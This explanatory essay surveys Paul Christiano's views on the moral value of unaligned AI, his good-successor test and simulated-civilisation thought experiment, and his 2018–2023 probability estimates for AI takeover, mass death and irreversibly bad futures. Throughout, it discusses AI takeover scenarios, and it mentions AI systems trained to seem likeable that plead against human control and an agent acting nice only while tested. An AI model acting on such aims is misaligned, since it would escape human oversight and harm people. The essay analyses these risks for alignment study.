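# Paul Christiano on the probability of AI doom and the moral value of unaligned AI

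## The question Christiano asked in 2018: what would an unaligned AI's future be worth?

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims of the people who build and use them. He finished a doctorate in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan 2021). The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel credits him with leading the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano later headed the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced models.

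In 2018, Christiano guessed how much value the future would hold under an AI that humans had failed to align. He later gave separate probabilities that AI takes over, that most people die, and that humanity's prospects collapse for good.

### Alignment, takeover and extinction

Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operators want, even if it fails. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. An unaligned AI pursues goals of its own that its makers did not intend. Such goals aren't necessarily bad, which is why Christiano's 2018 question is open.

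In an October 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano explained how people could end up building an unaligned AI. It is easy to train a system to raise profits, attract visits to a website or get users to press an approval button, but much harder to train one that is trying to help people work out what they want and get it. If machines make most of the world's decisions, the world moves towards whatever goals the machines pursue. Competition makes this worse, because a developer who goes slowly falls behind one who does not. Christiano called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, then guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, since people also want nicer things next year.

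In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world and humans cannot stop them. This could happen without a war. In one failure Christiano describes, autonomous corporations accumulate resources that no human directs. Takeover is distinct from extinction, since people could survive a takeover and a pandemic could cause extinction with no AI in charge. An irreversibly bad future is the broadest of these ideas and covers any outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, whether or not anyone dies. In 2023 Christiano gave separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and a ruined future, so readers who treat them as the same will misread his numbers.

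Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he came to the subject from a utilitarian concern for very large future populations, which led him to ask what could permanently change civilisation's course. His answers were that everyone could die or that different values could come to steer the world. A change in values could last because beings that optimise for something can entrench themselves and become hard to remove, much as humans have. A badly handled transition from humans to AI systems seemed to him the most likely cause of such a change.

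### What the 25% measures

Christiano published his essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* in May 2018. He asks the reader to imagine that human-made AI systems settle the whole universe and get what they want. That outcome could be good because the AI does what we want, or because the AI getting what it wants is good in itself, even though its wishes are not ours. The essay is about the second possibility, though Christiano spends most of his working time on making AI do what we want.

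Christiano said he felt very uncertain but, if forced to guess, would estimate that AI flourishing on its own terms recovers 25% of the expected value we lose by building unaligned AI. He said more thinking could lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. He gave no calculation for the 25% estimate.

On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, Christiano's guess of a quarter makes a future with unaligned AI worth 0.25. (The scale is an illustration; Christiano does not use one.) Unaligned AI would then be three-quarters as bad as extinction. The range he allows runs from 0%, which would make it exactly as bad as extinction, to above 90%, which would make it less than a tenth as bad and close to tolerable.

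Christiano's guess of 25% probably doesn't much change what anyone should do. In the interview he considered an AI whose future was half as good as humanity's, and said that preventing it would then be half as important as preventing extinction, a factor of two that is "not going to be decisive". The same reasoning applies more strongly to his own guess. On the scale above, a research programme that lowers the chance of unaligned AI by one percentage point saves 0.01 if unaligned AI is worthless, 0.0075 if the 25% is right, and 0.001 if the answer is 90%. The moral estimate would start to overturn priorities only near the top of the range.

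The essay is mostly about the rest of the universe and largely sets aside what happens to people on Earth, so the 25% doesn't measure how many humans survive. A universe could score well with humanity gone, or badly if a few billion people lived comfortably on one planet while something worthless used up everything else. The 25% is also a share of value, not the probability of any event.

### The good-successor test

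An average over all unaligned AIs is of little use to someone deciding whether to build a particular one. For that Christiano defines a good successor: an AI he would rather hand the world to than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. On the same scale the gamble is worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,

so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. This is a demanding standard. The half-as-good AI from the interview fails it by a wide margin. A competent aligned AI passes trivially, since giving it the keys does not give up any control, and the interesting cases are the unaligned ones.

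We can't work out from the 25% guess alone how many unaligned AIs would pass as good successors, because the answer depends on how value is distributed among them. If every unaligned AI were worth either 0 or 1, an average of 0.25 would mean that one in four passes, weighting each AI by how likely people are to build it. If the failures were worth 0.1 each instead of 0, only one in six would need to be worth 1 to produce the same average. If every unaligned AI were worth exactly 0.25, none would pass. These are again illustrations, not Christiano's calculations.

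His remarks to 80,000 Hours suggest he had something like the mixed picture in mind. He said most things would not be close to optimal, and that it would be surprising if they were. But he thought some very inhuman kinds of AI would be close to optimal, and he wanted to know which AIs we should be happy to build and which would be a great tragedy to create.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary drafted partly with language models, rightly argues that the essay offers little support for choosing 10% in its definition. A 1% chance of extinction in the gamble would raise the bar to 0.99, and a 50% chance would lower it to 0.5. The 10% is best read as a way of saying "nearly as good as aligned AI", not as a forecast of how likely an attempt at alignment is to end in extinction.

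### Good wishes and moral patients

Christiano thinks that whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake (for example, because it can suffer), is a separate question from whether it would be good to satisfy the AI's wishes. Some people combine the two and come to favour unaligned AI out of compassion. They reason that if an AI can suffer, we ought to care about it, and that caring about it means letting it have what it wants. But an AI could be capable of terrible pain and want nothing except paperclips. We would then have strong reason to treat it kindly and equally strong reason not to let it control the galaxies.

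Christiano thinks the quality of an AI's preferences matters most for the long-run future. In reply to a reader of the essay, he wrote that what the AI prefers seems far more important than what it experiences. Good experiences could arise by accident if an AI wanted a lot of some object that turned out to be conscious, but he thought that if nobody was aiming at them, there would probably be too few to matter.

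Robert Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, drew a comparison with pigs. He wants them to have good lives but would not hand them a large share of the economy to organise as they see fit. Christiano agreed with the structure of the argument. He cares about the welfare of AI systems and expects that they will probably be moral patients at some point, but he said one could believe this and still think it a terrible error to create such beings or give them more authority over the world. He worried that most people tie moral concern so tightly to liberty and self-determination that public debate would not separate the question of AI welfare from these other questions.

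### Children, PepsiCo and the risk of sympathy

Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They agree that a universe given over to making paperclips would be a waste, but doubt that a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from seeing AI systems as our children, and argues that corporations, which people also make, are no worse a comparison. An optimist might picture automated children settling the universe and making some strange analogue of art, but one can equally picture an automated PepsiCo settling it to maximise profit, or some leftover of profit whose point everyone has forgotten.

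Christiano says PepsiCo's expansion might be valuable, but that this is far from obvious. He also says that neither comparison is remotely accurate. The PepsiCo case shows that we can't assume a sophisticated system's goals are worth having just because it is sophisticated and we made it, but it gives no evidence about what fraction of AIs would turn out like PepsiCo.

A historical version of the comparison with children is that we would resent it if our ancestors had gone to great lengths to impose their values on us, so perhaps we should not do the same to AI. Christiano told Wiblin that the analogy was reasonable to consider, but that he took little from it. Wiblin found it even less persuasive, because people today are much like people of five hundred years ago, but with more information and more time to think, whereas an AI might differ from us in its whole design.

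Christiano also worries about sympathy for AI systems for a practical reason. Companies can train these systems to have almost any surface quality, including likeability. A system with PepsiCo's goals might then be much better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. In the interview he imagined AI systems that want "random garbage" and plead eloquently against people imposing values on them. A corporation can't make that plea for itself, and people ultimately own it. An AI that held property might lobby for itself and have a plausible moral claim, so Christiano doubted that society would simply take its resources away. He called his opinions here 40% views rather than 80% ones.

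He recognises the opposite danger, that humans could be terrible to AI, as they have been to other creatures that deserved better. He proposes studying what kind of AI we are building and acting with compassion while we are unsure whether it suffers. He wanted the research done early, before the subject became emotionally and politically charged.

### Why a good successor is only Plan B

Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. His main reason is option value. Handing over the universe is more or less irreversible, while an aligned AI leaves every choice open, including the choice to create very different minds later. He stresses that people on both sides of the argument can want a universe eventually full of morally valuable AI. They disagree about whether to settle for whatever we can build today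 or to keep the ability to reflect first.

Suppose, in an example that is again not Christiano's, that some unaligned AI has an 80% chance of being as good as an aligned one and a 20% chance of being worthless. If an aligned AI is worth 1, building the unaligned one yields 0.8 in expectation. With an aligned AI, we could spend a century studying the matter and then go ahead only if the answer was favourable, which yields close to 1. The advantage comes from being able to find out before committing. It would shrink if later reflection were unlikely to teach us anything, but Christiano sees no sign that we will have satisfactory answers about what life is worth creating by the time AI arrives, and he expects us to get wiser. He also rejects the idea that greater intelligence brings greater moral value. He writes that the topic scares him a bit because it seems to license happy hopes, and because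 we get to build AI only once, we won't get to correct those hopes through experience.

Christiano calls an unaligned AI that is a good successor a "plausible Plan B" if aligned AI proves too difficult. Deciding which AIs are good successors is a separate problem from alignment, and it might be much easier or much harder. Very few people had worked on it, and his best guess was that it was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy at the time.

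The arithmetic helps explain why he rated it so highly. In the all-or-nothing illustration, people who fail at alignment and build an unaligned AI at random get 0.25 on average, while people who know which quarter of the possible AIs is good, and can build one of those on purpose, get 1. But Plan B only helps people who see in time that alignment is failing and can still choose what to build instead. Someone who loses control of an AI by accident cannot pick its goals, so their average stays at 0.25. Plan B also requires that at least one unaligned AI would be a good successor, which Christiano argued for using the golden rule and a thought experiment about simulated civilisations.

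## Why some unaligned AIs might be good successors, and the objections

Christiano often met people in AI alignment who thought that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He gave them two arguments, one from ordinary morality and a much stranger one about simulated civilisations. He was trying to show only that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He thought that if any would be, many probably would be, and that it would then be important to find out which.

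### The golden rule, extended to aliens

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, and not just because kindness tends to be repaid. He wants to relieve suffering even when the sufferers have little to offer him, largely because he would want the same from them if their positions were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth exploit the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he would be uncomfortable with one country exploiting another.

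If alignment is difficult, Christiano argues, our relationship with an unaligned AI may be like our relationship with aliens. We hold all the power because we got here first. If we used that power to refuse to build any unaligned AI, we might well die out or end up with an AI that pleases nobody. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand control to something utterly alien.

The strength of this argument depends on where the AI comes from. If the AI were, like us, a random draw from all the civilisations that evolution might produce, we would have no reason to prefer ourselves except that we are us. Christiano says he would then find the argument extremely compelling. But companies train real AI systems on human text and reward them for useful work, so their goals may not resemble those of any evolved creature. Christiano accepts that there are almost certainly differences and calls the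 situation very confusing.

Another weakness of the comparison with aliens is that any inhabitants of Alpha Centauri already have lives that we could ruin, while an AI that nobody has built has no interests yet. It is hard to say whom we wrong by not building it. Christiano's second argument partly avoids this problem because it concerns a policy that many civilisations might follow and that could benefit existing ones.

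### An exchange of worlds

Christiano asks the reader to consider a way of building AI that he himself calls implausible:

1. Start with a simulation of Earth.
2. Keep running it, and restart it as often as necessary, until evolution produces human-level intelligence and a civilisation.
3. Stop when that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, and test whether its people would give a simulated alien civilisation control of their own world rather than risk extinction.
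4. If they would, show them the real world and hand them the keys. Otherwise, try again.

The AI in this scheme is the simulated population itself, not a machine the population builds. It counts as unaligned because these people have their own goals. Christiano says the plan makes sense only if they would be much more powerful than us and less likely to destroy themselves, which he thinks likely. They would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, so they could overtake us soon after their release. An ecological disaster would not threaten them as it does us. They would also find it easier to align the AI they went on to build, because it would not think much faster than they do.

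If every civilisation followed this strategy, each would give up its home and get a new one from another civilisation that had simulated it. Christiano thinks this shuffle is much better for everyone than accepting a 10% chance of extinction. In principle, it would save the roughly one hundred civilisations in every thousand that would be destroyed by taking that chance.

The test in the third step protects cooperative civilisations from uncooperative ones. Without it, uncooperative civilisations would keep their own planets and also receive new ones, at the expense of the civilisations that gave theirs away. The test limits the exchange to cooperative civilisations, so uncooperative ones have only their own planets to depend on.

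If only one civilisation in ten would accept the trade, the simulators would need about ten attempts to find one, and the project would take ten times the resources. Christiano thinks the calculation otherwise depends little on how many accept. He also doubts that the simulators would need to run a whole civilisation up to the moment of decision. They could simulate many individuals and groups making the relevant decisions, and he imagines predicting what the modern human world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people. The simulated people would have to believe that they had evolved naturally, so the simulators might give them a convincing evolutionary record and sky.

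### Why a selfish civilisation might cooperate

Christiano thinks the argument works under two rival theories of rational choice. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its own situation. A civilisation that didn't yet know whether it was the simulator or the simulated would want both to cooperate, so it should cooperate now.

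Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. This seems to mean that a civilisation should keep its world, because giving it away does not cause anyone else to give the civilisation a new one. Christiano replies that the civilisation has little reason to think it is outside the test. Its own world might be part of somebody else's test, and in that case trying to release the aliens would cause its own release.

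Some invented numbers show how much this reply depends on the chance of being inside a test. Call that chance *p*. Let release be worth 1 to those inside and failing the test be worth 0. A civilisation on the outside can take the gamble from the good-successor test, worth 0.9, or hand over to aliens whose future it values at *v*. Cooperation is the better choice when

*p* > (1 − *p*)(0.9 − *v*).

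If the civilisation places no value on the aliens' future (*v* = 0), its probability *p* of being inside a test must exceed about 47%. If *v* is 0.5, *p* must exceed about 29%. If *p* is only 1%, *v* must be at least 0.89, so the civilisation must already regard the aliens as very nearly good successors. The causal version of the argument therefore adds much only for people who take the simulation possibility very seriously. Christiano also notes that the argument depends on how well the simulators can read intentions, and on whether a civilisation could look nice and then defect.

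### From one strange case to many

Christiano calls the scheme "hideously intractable" as a way to make an AI, and "completely insane". A later forum post on a similar plan, *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned...*, estimates that simulating a species' evolution would cost many orders of magnitude too much to be competitive, though it suggests that designers could remove several orders of magnitude of waste. This impracticality doesn't defeat Christiano's argument, because he needs the scheme only as an example of an unaligned AI that we should be willing to put in charge.

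Christiano extends his argument from one good successor to many by asking how much the conditions in which a successor evolves matter. He imagines planets that are 10% smaller or larger than ours, random events chosen to favour life, and a smaller population that evolves over more generations. He has a weak intuition that none of these changes would make a big moral difference. But they are all small departures from natural evolution, while training a system to predict text and complete tasks is a large one. His examples therefore make it plausible that many evolved civilisations would be good successors, but give much less reason to think that the AI systems companies build would be.

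The test also selects for only one virtue. The post *Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticises Christiano for defining niceness largely as a willingness to hand over control. A civilisation could pass and still treat its animals or minorities appallingly. The post adds that it is unclear how detailed a simulation must be to predict behaviour in the real world. Running the test could also do harm. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* points out that creatures that evolve to human-level intelligence can probably feel pain, and that further civilisations simulated inside theirs would multiply the suffering. If only one civilisation in ten passes, the simulators may put nine others through this and then not release them.

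### Can anyone predict what the simulated people would do?

In a long exchange under the essay in 2018 about whether the test could work, a commenter pointed out that it isn't enough to find a civilisation willing to hand over control. If it would hand control to anybody, then releasing it is no better than releasing a civilisation chosen at random. We want one that would check its own successors as carefully as we check it, and those successors must check theirs.

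The commenter pictured civilisations as points in a network, with each passing control to others with some probability until the chain ends in extinction, an aligned AI or some other final state. Suppose, using made-up numbers, each cooperative civilisation has a 30% chance of solving alignment, a 5% chance of dying out and a 65% chance of passing control to another cooperative civilisation. The chain then ends in an aligned AI with probability 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. If one handover in ten goes to an impostor that ruins everything, the probability falls to 0.30 / 0.415, or about 72%. In this model, even a test that lets through a fair number of impostors could be worth having, though the benefit disappears if most of the civilisations that pass the test are impostors.

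Christiano thought a simple rule could handle the recursion, under which we should release the simulated people with whatever probability we think they would run this same scheme. The commenter replied that we understand alien evolution and societies too poorly to judge that, and that the problem is plausibly about as hard as alignment. Anyone who could make such predictions might be able to use them to align an AI built from evolutionary simulations.

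Computing power was also a problem. A perfectly simulated civilisation uses less of it than its simulators do, and any civilisation that it simulates uses less again, so we can't simply let the aliens run their own simulation project and watch. Christiano answered that we could fake the result. Simulating a person who believes they have seen the output of an enormous computation takes about as much computing power as simulating a brain, and much less than doing the computation. We could also test the aliens under many different conditions and recruit some of them to explain how their society makes decisions.

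Christiano's answer deals well with the computing problem but less well with the problem of judgement. Watching people in a thousand staged situations tells us a lot about them if they don't suspect the staging. But his own argument for causal decision theorists requires a civilisation to take seriously the idea that it is being tested, which gives it a reason to act nice whether or not it is nice.

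### Does the argument count kindness twice?

Another commenter asked whether Christiano meant the golden rule as a claim about what to value or about how to act. The commenter suggested that someone who cares about aliens for their own sake and also uses updateless decision theory might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. Christiano replied that the intuition comes before any clear separation between values and decision theory. He said that if decision theory explains the intuition, then the intuition is weaker evidence about values, and vice versa. He added that he might still endorse some forms of double counting.

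The two arguments aren't independent, because someone who accepts the simulation argument has less reason to think that alien flourishing is good in itself.

The same commenter distinguished two ways for a successor to be good. The future it creates might be good by our values, or our willingness to hand over control might lead distant civilisations to put aligned AI in charge elsewhere. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the second. On that view, an AI could count as a good successor even if we didn't much like what it did with our galaxy.

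### Is a good successor just an aligned AI under another name?

One reader thought that Christiano had confused an AI that has roughly human values with one that people deliberately designed to have them. The reader argued that we would hand the universe to a simulated civilisation only if we hoped its values were close enough to ours, and that a civilisation with such values is aligned. Another reader replied that Christiano defines alignment narrowly, as trying to do what one's operators want, and that the simulated civilisation has no operators whose wishes it is trying to follow. The first reader accepted that this cleared up the confusion, but still thought that an AI's moral worth must depend on what it actually does.

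A commenter raised a related objection that is harder to answer by defining terms. They argued that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with random goals would almost certainly be a bad successor. A good one would have to come from a process that roughly copies our values, such as a rerun of evolution or an attempt at alignment that nearly worked. Christiano can accept this, since his own example is a rerun of evolution. But if the commenter is right, Plan B is less separate from alignment than he hoped, because the easiest good successors to build might come from alignment attempts that nearly worked.

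### Could an unaligned AI be worse than extinction?

Christiano's guess that unaligned AI recovers 25% of the lost value came with a range that started at 0%. Two objections challenge that floor.

A commenter who gives special weight to suffering would accept an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create much more suffering, but feared that it might. Evolution produced pain in many kinds of animals, so pain may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage. An indifferent superintelligence could build vast numbers of worker minds that feel pain, and it might have no need for the empathy that humans evolved while living among equals. It is more likely to create suffering by accident if even very simple programs can suffer.

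If a quarter of unaligned AIs were worth 1, a tenth were worth −1 and the rest were worth nothing, the average would be 0.15 instead of 0.25. If that tenth were worth −5, the average would be −0.25.

In 2024, Eric Neyman asked in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* whether the world that a misaligned AI creates "rounds to zero" or still has substantial positive value. One respondent, who credited Daniel Kokotajlo with raising the possibility of negative value in 2018, guessed that the expected value was below zero. Another thought that suffering produced as a by-product would be far less intense, for the same computing power, than happiness produced on purpose. Christiano had used the same reasoning to give little weight to valuable experiences that arise by accident, and anyone who accepts it there should also accept it for accidental suffering. The reasoning doesn't apply to suffering that an AI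 causes deliberately, for instance to carry out a threat.

The other objection is that aliens who already exist or will evolve later might otherwise settle the space around us. In that case, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that kills only us. Setting the value of extinction at 0 makes sense only if nobody else will use the universe. Suppose aliens would produce 30% of the value of an aligned future if we died out, but nothing if an AI from Earth got there first. Extinction would then be worth 0.3, and an unaligned AI worth 0.25 would be slightly worse. The respondent who doubted the danger of accidental suffering agreed with this point, and called misaligned AI "probably somewhat worse" than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, but considerably better than a universe that nobody ever uses.

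This respondent also guessed, with very little confidence, that a future controlled by other humans would have about two thirds of the value of one the respondent controlled, and a future controlled by AI perhaps a ninth. An AI future would then be worth about a sixth of a human one, not far below Christiano's estimate of a quarter. These figures leave out deals with distant civilisations, which the respondent thought might provide half the value of a misaligned AI's future.

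### Barnett's case for indifference

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argued that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. They want as much welfare in the universe as possible, no matter whose it is. An AI civilisation will satisfy its preferences whether or not they match ours. On this view, alignment matters only if it leads to more conscious beings or better lives, and Barnett found the arguments on both sides weak.

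Barnett expects that sophisticated AI systems will probably be conscious whatever their goals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 530 million years ago and was something like a flatworm. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, which suggests that consciousness isn't a rare accident. He also doubts that humans would use aligned AI to fill the universe with happy minds, because few people are total utilitarians and humans mostly create conscious creatures for other purposes, such as food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption.

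His conclusion applies only to total utilitarians. He thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive today, because an aligned AI would probably keep them alive and make them richer.

Barnett quotes Christiano's PepsiCo passage and says he is broadly more sympathetic to unaligned AIs. He argues that even an AI that wanted to maximise PepsiCo's profits might enjoy doing it, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch. He also expects AI systems trained on human writing to pick up human ideas of what is valuable, which would make their goals less random than people fear.

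Christiano and Barnett disagree less about consciousness than this suggests. Christiano wrote in the essay that compassionate people don't want to mistreat a conscious AI, and he accepted that an automated PepsiCo might be valuable. But he expects little good to happen unless somebody aims at it, whereas Barnett thinks a great deal of welfare could arise while conscious beings pursue other things.

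A critic who replied to Barnett's post agreed with Christiano on this point. The critic expected nearly all moral value to come from people who deliberately use computing power to create good lives. Even if such people owned only a tenth of resources, the critic argued, they could buy computing power cheaply from the rest, who might care more about land on Earth or owning the best-looking stars. The critic added that two civilisations trying to create good experiences might still differ a hundredfold in how much good they got from the same computer. Barnett replied that happiness counts equally whether someone seeks it for selfish or altruistic reasons. The critic answered that ten billion selfish humans would use a universe very inefficiently. Barnett took that as another argument against alignment, because alignment might enrich a small human population, while an unaligned AI future could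 support a far larger population.

Another reply to Barnett used a toy model with a million possible value systems, all compatible with human moral concepts. Humans hold a random selection of them, unaligned AIs hold another, and each holder's values get equal weight. We know that the human selection includes the critic's values, but we don't know whether the AI selection does. If humans hold a thousand of the million, the critic's values get a thousandth of the human future. They get only a millionth of the AI future on average, because the AIs will probably not hold them. Treating every other value system as worthless favors the critic's case, and Barnett would say that AI systems trained on human data don't draw their values at random. Still, the model shows that sharing our moral concepts is a much weaker condition than sharing our values.

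I find the critics more persuasive on what a universe could contain, but Barnett has found a weakness in Christiano's case for option value.

That case assumes that people who keep control will use it to reflect. If they mostly spend their resources on themselves, as Barnett expects, keeping the choice open is worth much less. Barnett's expectation is a guess, and so is the view of Neyman's more optimistic respondent, that more than half of intergalactic computing power under human control would go to projects people had chosen after careful reflection.

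Barnett's pessimism about humans doesn't make a default unaligned AI attractive. His first critic pointed out that if both humans and default AIs would waste most of the universe, a carefully constructed successor with broadly reasonable moral views would be far better than either. That is close to Christiano's Plan B, but it requires people to choose the successor, and an AI that seizes power doesn't give them that choice. Neyman's respondent thought the seizure itself was evidence about the AI's values, since its makers had evidently failed to give it values that would stop it from taking control. In Christiano's proposal, people hand control to a simulated civilisation only after it has shown that it would give up control of its own world.

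## The probabilities up to 2023: takeover, mass death and a ruined future

Several interviewers asked Christiano between 2018 and early 2023 how badly AI might turn out. Many of his answers fall between 10% and 20%, but he was estimating the probabilities of different things.

### How much of the future he expected to lose

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, Christiano put the alignment problem at "like 10% doominess". When an interviewer asked what that meant, he said he expected the future to be 10% worse on average because people fail to align AI. This is a share of value, like the 25% in his 2018 essay, and different probabilities could produce it. For example, a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would each reduce expected value by 10%.

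The 10% covered only failures of alignment in Christiano's narrow sense. He left out most of the other things people worry about, as well as the danger that an AI we build then builds another that wants to destroy everything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much more pessimistic research group, tended to treat that danger as part of the same problem. Christiano thought this was a problem for the first AI, which would be smarter than us and better placed to solve it.

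He was more hopeful than MIRI partly because he saw several "saving throws", or separate chances for things to go right. He gave odds of only two to one that there was a non-trivial problem, and at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve it on paper in advance. People might also get by through trial and error, or refuse to build an AI that would destroy what they valued. His last saving throw, also the theme of the 2018 essay, was that even an unaligned AI is "probably not that bad". He said this contributed little to his optimism, but his 10% already allows for whatever value an unaligned AI would create. Anyone who reduces the 10% by a quarter because of the essay is therefore counting that value twice.

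Christiano thought a 10% loss was a lot. A hundred separate problems of that size would leave 0.9^100 of the future's value, or about one part in 38,000, so there can't be many problems that large. He guessed that really good research might cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and that one extra person could do a thousandth of that work. That person would save one part in 20,000 of the expected value of the future, which he called a good deal.

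In another interview published the same month, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said he had moved slightly towards seeing misaligned AI as a smaller fraction of the total problem, though "still a big chunk".

In 2021, Christiano told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. When Filan asked whether this assumed that alignment fails, Christiano said it did not. If we definitely failed as badly as possible, he said, the loss would be close to 100%, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth. That is gloomier than his guess in the essay that unaligned AI recovers a quarter of the lost value. The two statements are consistent if the worst failures are much worse than the average unaligned AI. Otherwise, he had become more pessimistic about what such an AI would do with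 the universe.

In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander listed estimates of the risk of human extinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He put Christiano's estimate at 10–20%, above the median machine learning researcher's 5–10% and below the roughly 30% given by the average person working on alignment. Christiano had given Filan the same range, but as an estimate of lost value, and people could lose most of the future's value without anyone dying.

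### Two numbers from one podcast

The confusion became public after 22 April 2023, when the podcast Bankless released the episode *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*. Christiano said there was maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also said that overall there might be up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

Journalists put different numbers in their headlines. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported both the 10–20% and 50% figures, with the first in the headline. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* had the 50% in its headline. Someone who saw only the headlines could reasonably think that Christiano had contradicted himself.

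The hosts had raised the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who expects an extremely fast transformation once people develop advanced AI. Christiano said his own view was a bit less extreme and described change that speeds up over time. He thought that if AI killed people, it would most likely do so after they had deployed it everywhere. Bove quotes him as saying that if all those systems were then trying to kill us, "they would definitely kill us."

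### The breakdown he published days later

Christiano then wrote a short post that answered each version of the question separately. He said in the comments that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted the numbers he gave on a podcast. In the post, "powerful AI" means AI strong enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
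| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Irreversibly bad future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% extinction without a takeover; 15% some other permanent failure |

The rows overlap, so 22%, 20% and 46% can't be added together. The third row includes all of the first row, and the second row includes half of the first.

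The post's numbers agree with the podcast's when we compare answers to the same question. The 10–20% chance of a takeover with "many, most humans dead" corresponds to the 11% in the second row. The spoken range naturally goes higher, because "many" is a weaker condition than "most". The 50/50 chance of doom corresponds to the 46% in the third row. Alexander's 10–20% is also a fair summary of Christiano's view of extinction, but it is less than half his estimate for a ruined future.

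Most people are still alive in more than half of the ruined futures. Subtracting the 20% chance that most people die from the 46% chance of a ruined future leaves 26 percentage points, of which 11 are takeovers that most people survive and 15 are other permanent failures. The 46% figure surprised people who followed the subject, including one commenter who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90% but had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%.

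The division between the 15% and the 7% is one he had already drawn for AI Impacts, between failures that are our problem and failures that will be the AI's problem. The 9% reflects his expectation that AI will speed everything up. He had told Filan that a future nuclear war might look to us as though "our crazy AI" had started it, even though many generations of change had gone by from the AI systems' point of view. He compared this to calling today's nuclear weapons a risk of the industrial revolution, which he thought was a reasonable way to count the risk.

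The last 15% covers outcomes such as driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Christiano had told Filan that, apart from misalignment, this kind of risk scared him most. Society is slowly working out what it wants, and AI will change how people talk and think about that. If we end up somewhere bad, we may have become people who are happy there, with nobody outside to tell us to try again.

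Christiano's 46% covers only irreversibly bad futures, so the remaining 54% can include futures that aren't good. One reader gave the example of a dictator whom AI keeps in power, who might rule horribly for a thousand years and then be replaced by something better. The table has no row for such a future.

The ten years in the table begin when powerful AI arrives, not on a fixed date. In 2018, Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. In 2021 he gave Filan 5–10% for ten years, 25% for twenty and 50% for forty. The 2021 figures were for an easier milestone, a world that AI has made much more productive, and he expected humans to become completely obsolete one to five years after that. So between 2018 and 2021 he came to expect the change to take longer, although his estimate of the expected loss from misalignment stayed the same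 or rose.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Christiano told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He said they were best guesses with no calibrated model behind them, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his day job. He didn't recommend deferring to that number, and definitely not to the others.

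His definitions were also loose. By "most humans die" he meant more than half, and he said the probability of this was fairly close to the fraction of humans he expected to die. He also assumed that a non-takeover disaster that killed most people was about as likely as one that killed everyone, though he wasn't sure this was exactly his view. Another reader noticed that the 11% counted only deaths within ten years, while the 22% had no time limit. Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover risk fell within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough for the difference to matter.

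One researcher replied with his own estimates of 24% for takeover and 31% for doom overall, with a 33% chance that events would fit none of his categories. He thought the similarity to Christiano's numbers mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. He was also more sceptical than Christiano of catastrophes without a takeover, because he thinks the world is robust. Christiano replied that takeover is a real possibility, that a lot will happen in the ten years after powerful AI, and that the world is reasonably robust against extinction. He thinks it is much less robust against takeover and other failures, since nothing outside the system pushes it back on course. He said his probabilities added little beyond quantifying these views.

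All this makes it risky to read a trend into the figures. In 2019, he had already told AI Impacts that his answers varied more from day to day than his views changed. His 10% from that year can't be compared directly with the 22% or 46% from 2023, because it measured lost value and excluded takeovers by later AI. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 post is the 15%. If each such takeover loses three-quarters of the future's value, as the essay's guess implies, a 15% chance of one reduces expected value by about 11%. If each loses nearly everything, as he suggested to Filan, the reduction is nearly 15%. Both results lie within the 10–20% he gave in 2021, and the lower one is close to his 2019 figure.

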